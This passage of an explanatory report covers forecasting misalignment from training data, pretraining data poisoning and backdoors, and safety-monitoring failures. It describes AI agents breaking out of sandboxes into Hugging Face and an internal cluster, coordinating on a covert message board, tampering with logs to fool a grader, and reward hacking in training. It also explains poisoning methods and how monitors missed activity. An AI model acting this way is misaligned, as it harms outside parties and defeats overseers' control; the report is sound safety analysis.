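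The two main measures are balanced accuracy and AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts on a set where half the true answers are yes, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only 22 per cent of the test cases were yes, so always forecasting no would be right 78 per cent of the time. AUROC measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen yes case receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

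Frontier models did poorly when asked directly. Given 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 48.8 per cent and Fable 5 reached 51.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore built a forecaster from four signals:

- α is how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other datasets.
- γ is a rating of how coherently the dataset displays this misbehaviour. One AI model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another turns the report into a score.
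- B is the dataset's highest such score for any of the 16 misbehaviours. It reflects Betley's finding that a flaw in one area can spread to others.
- b is how often the model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, combines them:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

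Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, it is 48 per cent. γ and B nearly always rise together, and B already contains the information γ would add, so the minus sign in front of γ does not mean that data full of deception makes deception less likely. Dropping γ leaves the forecasts as good as before.

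The forecaster reached a balanced accuracy of 69.7 per cent and an AUROC of 0.801. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model forecasts its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best frontier model asked directly (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Open-weight model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| α alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 |
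| α and b, without reading the dataset | 0.736 |
| All four signals | 0.801 |

Much of the forecasting success comes from knowing which misbehaviours are common. A forecaster that uses only α beats every frontier model asked directly. But α can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because it is the same for both. Reading the data matters more for that comparison. When Chen and colleagues ranked cases within one type of misbehaviour, α alone scored exactly 0.5, α and b together scored 0.70, and all four signals scored 0.79.

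The 426 test questions also come from only five models and nine datasets, and six of the nine datasets are versions of the same collection of conversations, so the questions provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would. When the researchers redrew the split between training and test cases at random, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The method clearly beats chance, but its exact accuracy on a new dataset is uncertain.

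An accuracy of about 70 per cent would also produce many false alarms. Suppose the forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time on both yes and no cases. If 220 of 1,000 cases were yes, it would catch 154 of them and raise 234 false alarms. If only 10 were yes, it would catch 7 and raise 297 false alarms. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a warning led only to a closer look, but a developer who threw out all the flagged data would lose much of it needlessly.

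### Using the forecasts to clean data

Chen and colleagues tried using the forecasts to decide which examples to remove. Their system dropped 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's own filter. On the multiple-choice problems, the four models tested picked up less misalignment from the cleaned data than from the full set, but the gains were mostly tiny. For GPT-4.1, bad answers rose by 1.17 percentage points with the cleaned data and 1.28 with the full set, but by only 0.73 when 244 conversations were deleted at random. The method worked better when the data contained more harmful material. With 10 per cent flattering business advice mixed in, it cut the added misalignment by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another.

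A behavioural audit of GPT-4.1 showed little benefit from filtering. One AI model talked with the fine-tuned model for up to 30 turns, and another scored how worrying the fine-tuned model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score over 1,500 conversations was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Either the ordinary conversations contained little worth removing, or answers to multiple-choice problems are a poor guide to behaviour in long conversations, or both.

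### From a thousand examples to a web corpus

All the experiments with real language in this line of work use fine-tuning on datasets that are tiny by pretraining standards. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples at a time and Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400, while the Olmo team's final mix drew on more than 3 billion web documents. Nobody has shown that a forecaster can predict how the finished model will misbehave by reading a web corpus.

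There are good reasons to expect flawed web text to have a milder effect than Betley's data, in which every example shows the assistant itself deceiving a user. On the web, insecure code appears alongside secure code and complaints about insecure code, all written by different people, so a model can learn that some programmers are careless without becoming careless itself. Post-training then adds many examples of good behaviour.

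But dilution can hide a flaw as well as weaken it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, honest conversations, then tested it on Betley's questions. When 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model responded normally to a remark about boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned replies 8.7 per cent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. A web corpus contains many such accidental pairings. A reader trying to foresee their effects would have to notice both the bad material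 and whatever accompanies it.

Harmful effects are harder to foresee when only a small sample of the data is read. The forecaster's reader looks at 10 to 20 per cent of a 1,000-example dataset, which is enough to characterise it. A random sample of 200 documents from a web corpus would almost certainly include a theme found in one document in 20, but would have only a 2 per cent chance of including one found in one document in 10,000. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, the rarer theme would still appear in 300,000. Classifiers can search the whole corpus, but only for content that someone has specified in advance.

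Even a correct reading of the corpus may not be enough to foresee harmful effects, because later training can reverse the corpus's effect, as it did for the model given bad examples about AI throughout pretraining.

A more promising approach is to train small models on a proposed corpus and see what they do. In Chen's study, frontier models made much better forecasts when they were shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. However, small models may not show the effects that matter, since insecure code consistently misaligned only the largest open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests. Chen and colleagues suggest making forecasts from early copies of the large model, before its pretraining is complete. This would catch problems while the data can still be changed, but the developer would be measuring the effects of the corpus rather than predicting them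 from the text.

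## Can outsiders plant behaviour in a model through the web?

In the experiments described so far, the flaws in the training data were either accidental or introduced by researchers. But anyone can publish a web page, edit Wikipedia or comment on a blog, and a crawler may later copy that text into a corpus that many developers use. Someone who wants to poison the data therefore needs no access to a developer's computers, and can write text that a filter is likely to let through.

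A poisoner might try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Or they might try to spread propaganda, so that the model repeats a claim to anyone who asks about the subject. The two seem to differ in how many documents they require and how well their effects survive post-training.

### Early evidence that poisoning was practical

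Researchers studying the effects of poisoned data had usually assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was realistic for ten image datasets published as lists of links. The content behind a link can change after the dataset's maintainer records it, and the team calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two large datasets for about $60.

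*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers download. These copies can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. The paper estimated that an attacker could affect up to 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, although Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure much lower. The researchers made no edits, and at the time knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

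Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for each image. Carlini and colleagues added a check to the most popular download program so that it can discard images that no longer match their hashes. The check also rejects many good images, because resizing an image changes its hash. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million still matched. The team also notified Wikipedia and suggested holding back each copy of its content until editors have had time to correct it.

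Common Crawl is harder to protect. A hash can show that a page matches an earlier, trusted version, but Common Crawl has no trusted version to compare with and no editors looking for malicious changes.

### The 250-document study

Early pretraining experiments measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which they had planted. Three of the four behaviours they tried to plant measurably survived post-training. Two were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish or repeat its confidential instructions, and the third was a bias towards particular products or false facts. The gibberish backdoor survived even when the planted share was 0.001 per cent. The fourth, answering harmful requests after a trigger,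 failed because the models never learned to answer such requests coherently.

In DeepSeek's corpus, 0.1 per cent would be 33 billion tokens, far more than most outsiders could place, so the growth of training data seemed to offer some protection.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planting a behaviour takes more poisoned documents as models and their training data grow. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard corpus had about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into each corpus they inserted 100, 250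 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish, and they trained each combination of model size, corpus size and document count with three random seeds.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

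The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest corpus, that is:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

In the smallest model's standard corpus, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent.

### Why a fixed number matters

If success depended on the planted share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest, or roughly 5,400. At the same share, poisoning DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take nearly 700,000 documents. If the number needed is fixed, 250 would still be enough, though they would make up only one token in every 79 million. A larger corpus might even be easier to poison, because it draws on more places where someone could plant text.

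Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text they train on. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Clean documents don't contain it, so training on more of them doesn't teach a model that something other than gibberish should follow it.

Two further experiments support the finding that planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of examples, however much clean data there is. In one, the team resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor's success depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. In the other, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

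These results fall far short of showing that 250 web pages could make a frontier model dangerous. Producing gibberish is a nuisance and easy for a model to learn. DeepSeek's corpus is about 127 times larger than the largest one in the study, and nobody has tested whether the number of documents needed stays fixed over that range. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but cautions that it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

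### Does post-training remove a backdoor?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them planted, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an outside address. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request in another.

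The table shows how often the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt.

| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Most of the clean training made little difference. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0 per cent after training on example conversations, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. These rates allow 32 tries, so an agent could reach 92.7 per cent while issuing the command in only about 8 per cent of single tries. But an agent in daily use gets many tries, and one success may be enough for an attacker. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well on ordinary ability tests as agents trained on clean data,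 so a developer would not detect the behaviour from those tests.

This backdoor needed far more text than the gibberish one. The planted 0.1 per cent amounts to about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, and with 50,000, it did so on 0.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the drop to chance. The increase with model size is a bad sign for frontier models. But all three models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed number of documents would still work if the corpus grew along with the model.

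*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies a backdoor in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers inserted it themselves after pretraining, not through the web. The backdoor worked every time at first. Fine-tuning on clean data then cut its success rate to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained, and in one setting the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent.

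*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that made models of up to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. This training may have worked better than Hu and colleagues' because its preferences concerned the same behaviour as the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same collection, which concerned harmful requests, against a backdoor that affected computer commands. The mismatch can't be the full explanation, because their reinforcement learning used command-line tasks and still left the backdoor in place. Post-training can weaken a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know that one exists has no good reason to assume it is gone.

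### How much planted text reaches a corpus

The 250 documents in the experiments all reached the model, but filters would remove much of what someone posts on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if someone posted in public comment sections. They looked for comment sections on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4 per cent. They then put their own comments into saved copies of such pages and processed them with the filters used for Olmo 3. The text-extraction program kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters:

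0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So planted comments could in principle reach the corpus through about 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a corpus, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

This probably overestimates the danger. Many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show, and the team tested only one set of filters. The comments also averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would contain much less text than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. Advertisements did not work as a way to plant text, because their content does not appear in the page text that Common Crawl stores.

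Some people are already trying to poison training data as a protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Two trap the crawler in endless generated pages, and the third feeds it text and code with deliberate errors. The study found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Although 564 is more than 250, these documents were not written to teach a model a particular response to a trigger. The finding shows that hostile text gets into web archives, but it does not show that the text has changed any model.

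### Detecting poison and limiting the damage

The same study shows that ordinary filters offer little protection because they assess whether a document looks like good code, and faulty code can pass that test. A public filtering pipeline passed 93.6 per cent of the third tool's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code, yet 66.5 per cent of the tool's samples contained faults such as broken logic or invented facts.

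A filter built to find poisoned documents would have to be very accurate. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that catches 90 per cent still lets enough through when an attacker plants 2,500. The documents in the experiment on agents also read like normal technical writing, and one of the triggers was an ordinary file path, so a search for strange text would miss them.

Developers can reduce their exposure by changing what they collect. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. These measures would discard some useful discussion.

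Developers can also control what the finished model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical for agents than guaranteeing clean data, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. Software can check commands before they run, and a person can approve the risky ones. These checks work less well against a backdoor that adds subtle flaws to the code an agent writes, a case their experiment did not cover.

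Souly and colleagues point out that developers have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the developer can then examine both the corpus and the trained model. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers test how well such examinations work by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, then checking which ones survive and whether detection methods find them. These tests would also provide the missing evidence about frontier-sized models.

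### Propaganda aimed at training data

Propaganda has to compete with other text in the training data, whereas a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean documents. A false claim about a well-known company or war, for example, appears alongside many pages that contradict it. As with the herb that supposedly cures cancer, what a model learns should depend largely on the balance of claims about the subject. A small number of documents might therefore be enough to plant a false claim about an obscure topic but not about a popular one.

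The best measurements of the effects of planted opinions come from small models. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on web text plus short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which of two statements each model assigned a higher probability. The statements were identical except that one favoured the first company and the other favoured the second. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the preference for the favoured company when that text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

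| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining on the planted text clearly changed every model, but instruction training on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The backdoors in agents showed the opposite trend with size. In the largest model, using a hundredth as much planted text still left an effect of 2.3 points after instruction training, almost the same as with the full amount. Effects this small may be partly noise, because each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons.

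The 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues give more reason for concern. Their models, with up to 7 billion parameters, still favoured the planted products and false facts after two stages of post-training, and the effect did not clearly shrink in larger models. It extended to facts that ordinary web text states correctly, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The two studies used different post-training data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both measured the probabilities models assign to prepared sentences, not how often a chatbot would repeat the claims in conversation.

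Observing chatbots in use would not show how large the effect is, because a chatbot that repeats a propaganda site's claim may have learned it in pretraining or found it through a web search while answering.

Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to planted claims, because there is less genuine text to outweigh them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish used for backdoors but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

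## Where has safety engineering been thin in practice?

Checks on training data are only one part of the engineering that critics call thin. The rest surrounds a model while a company trains, tests and sells it. Every safeguard has flaws, so "thin" needs a definition, and four checks help to sort the cases:

1. Was there a safeguard against the harm at all?
2. Did it cover every use of the model that carried the risk?
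3. Did it work when a model or a user pushed against it?
4. Did the company keep it once it became costly?

A company that fails the second check can often fix the problem within weeks by extending what it already has. If it fails the third, it may have to design something new. Engineers can't fix a failure of the fourth, because it depends on incentives.

Safety testing sometimes requires switching a safeguard off. Testers who want to know whether a model could break into computers have to remove the filters that would block the attempt, which leaves only containment and monitoring to prevent harm.

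### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

At a press briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models not yet available outside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and may run without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He called this potentially a factor in recent incidents but did not name one. Chan knows the industry well, and had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but a general remark at a briefing is weaker evidence than a company's account of its own practice.

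On 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the riskiest because they combined strong abilities with tools and network access. It had not monitored all other training runs or all other uses of models with tools. OpenAI's monitoring is mostly chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, along with the actions themselves.

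The safeguard existed, but it did not cover everything, and tests of hacking ability were among the things it missed. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face suffered the consequences, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). He had reason to be harsh, but his criticism is hard to answer because a monitor that only watches would not affect the result of a hacking test, as a filter that blocks attacks would.

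### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation called ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks asks an agent to write a working attack on a flawed program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet.

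An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers use, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day, 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, one left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | – |
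| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | At about this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the evaluations |
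| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | – |
| 10–13 July | Found leaked passwords and used them to break into Hugging Face | – |
| 13–19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked the activity to the breach, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

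The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

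Containment failed the third check, because the agents found flaws in the package service that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Chain-of-thought monitoring failed the second, because OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations. But better software alone would not have prevented the breach. An ordinary security alert worked on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff investigated it, found that agents in the evaluation were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that there was no need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired the service and restarted the agents that had damaged it.

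OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had improved the system's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so one would expect the system to catch it. An alert also helps little if the people who receive it let the run continue.

There is also some dispute about how far monitors can trust the records. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said at the September briefing that the agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering transcripts of their reasoning. OpenAI confirms that agents tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. It says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Chan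 called the AI tools investigators used to go through those records "super, super unreliable".

### Misconfigured tests at outside evaluators

Developers also hire or invite outsiders to test their models. In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) described two such tests that spilled onto the public internet within days of each other.

The UK government's AI Security Institute began one of these tests on 25 July. It asked agents to attack a set of simulated networks and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute told the agents which networks they could attack and listed several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. It later identified 19 events that went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened accounts with outside companies and used an access key that another developer's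 agent had left publicly accessible. The other 17 involved that developer's models. Neither of Sol's actions was necessary for the task, and OpenAI reported no damage from them.

Monitoring worked better here than at OpenAI. The institute spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

The other test belonged to the security company Irregular, which told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then used login details it found there.

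Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, and according to Gioino, the models were running without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Irregular had also hosted the faulty environment in some of Anthropic's cases. Headlines about one company after another therefore overstate the number of separate failures. The cases also show that a single contractor's mistake can expose several developers at once.

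### A released product and a withdrawn promise

Companies run these tests with fewer protections than their products have, so the tests are an incomplete guide to what customers get. xAI's chatbot Grok has failed in two cases while in public use. In one case, on 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model. It said the change, which was live for about 16 hours, had restored old instructions that led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. If that account is right, the immediate cause was an inadequately tested change rather than anything in the stored web corpus.

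In January 2026, users were getting Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. X first restricted image generation to paying customers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations that month. Anyone launching an image editor on a social network could have foreseen such requests, so a basic safeguard was either missing or far too weak.

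Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy bears on the fourth check. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It no longer promises this when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The argument is coherent, and the old promise might have done little good if nobody else had followed. But the strength of the commitment now depends partly on what rivals do. The UK government warned in 2023 that competition would have this kind of effect.

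### What the developers' accounts say about the cause

OpenAI traced the behaviour in the Hugging Face case mainly to reinforcement learning. Its investigators reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found agents earning rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a specified time on a mock social network, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time.

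The rewards reinforced these methods, and such probing became more common during one training run. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common, although the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same. OpenAI believes this habit came from legitimate training, in which agents learn to share work through an official tool. Agents without that tool then improvised a substitute.

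This is close to underspecification, since doing a task properly and bypassing it earned the same score. But the ambiguity came from tasks and graders that OpenAI had built, not from web data.

The evaluation then gave these habits plenty of room. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. They made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

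(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products allow. Once there, they divided the work, though they also got in one another's way. Some looked for weaknesses, others looked for passwords, and some gave up on their own tasks to gain access and gather information for the group.

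Much of this effort was pointless. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from the evaluation's public code. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

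Web text isn't needed to explain any of this. But OpenAI based its account on the evaluation itself and the reinforcement learning behind it, and that kind of investigation can't show how much pretraining contributed. Measuring that would require putting models with different pretraining through the same later training stages, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

OpenAI's repairs include changes to its pretraining data. The company is adding material on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, and tightening its filters on machine-written text that could pass on misaligned behaviour. So it expects pretraining data to affect how agents behave, even though it did not name that data as a cause of the breach.

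### Were the tests at fault?

One counterargument is that badly built tests explain the incidents better than the models' character does. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. Irregular told its models that they were offline, so a model that attacked a real website had been misinformed. The UK institute gave its agents internet access without rules for using it.

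After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. If this result holds up, customers face much less danger than the July events suggest.

The result is preliminary, however, and although it shows that the right instructions suppress the behaviour, the model may still have the tendency. Suppose better instructions cut the share of runs in which a model attacks outside computers from 30 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A developer would still see about 30 attacks in 10,000 runs.

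The agents' written reasoning also counts against the view that they simply misunderstood the exercise. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to the solution. Another held back until a fellow agent, which had no authority over it, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board, judged that the activity was wrong and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. A faulty test can't be the whole explanation, because agents facing much the same temptation behaved so differently. That variation also makes such systems hard to predict, whatever produced it.

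The models had also changed. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment, while a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Persistence is useful in an agent, and customers pay for it. Customers, like testers, also set tasks that are badly worded, missing a file or impossible. Faulty tests are therefore a better explanation for how the incidents began than for how far the agents went.

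### The first repairs

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, except where it had checked and restored access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It took these steps partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes as critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began rewriting the framework at the same time.

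In the new monitoring, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive systems. These check the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI first required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

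Monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. This helps to explain why coverage was partial before, but does not fully excuse it.

Other changes address the mistakes of 27 June more directly. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. In training, OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

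An incident on 20 September soon tested these repairs. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a configuration error that let some messages out to the internet and used the error to question a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

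That is a large improvement on July, when agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI began to shut the evaluation down. It is also another failure under the third check, because the network barrier and the automatic stop were both in place and neither worked. The agent also wasn't taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused frontier training again, abandoned that model's training and resumed the rest on 1 October.

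### Training without the live internet

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it no longer lets frontier models reach the live internet during training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement, an "offline world" made up of a large collection of saved web pages and copies of applications, where agents can still practise searching, browsing and using software. Agents can exchange messages only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

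In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI describes the offline world as coming before the September escape, and the agent escaped from it. Further strengthening followed the escape. Some reports instead present the offline world as a response to the escape.

OpenAI's switch to training agents on saved web pages doesn't address the concerns about web corpora, and strangers still wrote the text on those pages. But it lets the company inspect a page before an agent reads it. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that nobody outside OpenAI yet knows whether agents trained on saved pages will cope as well with the real web.

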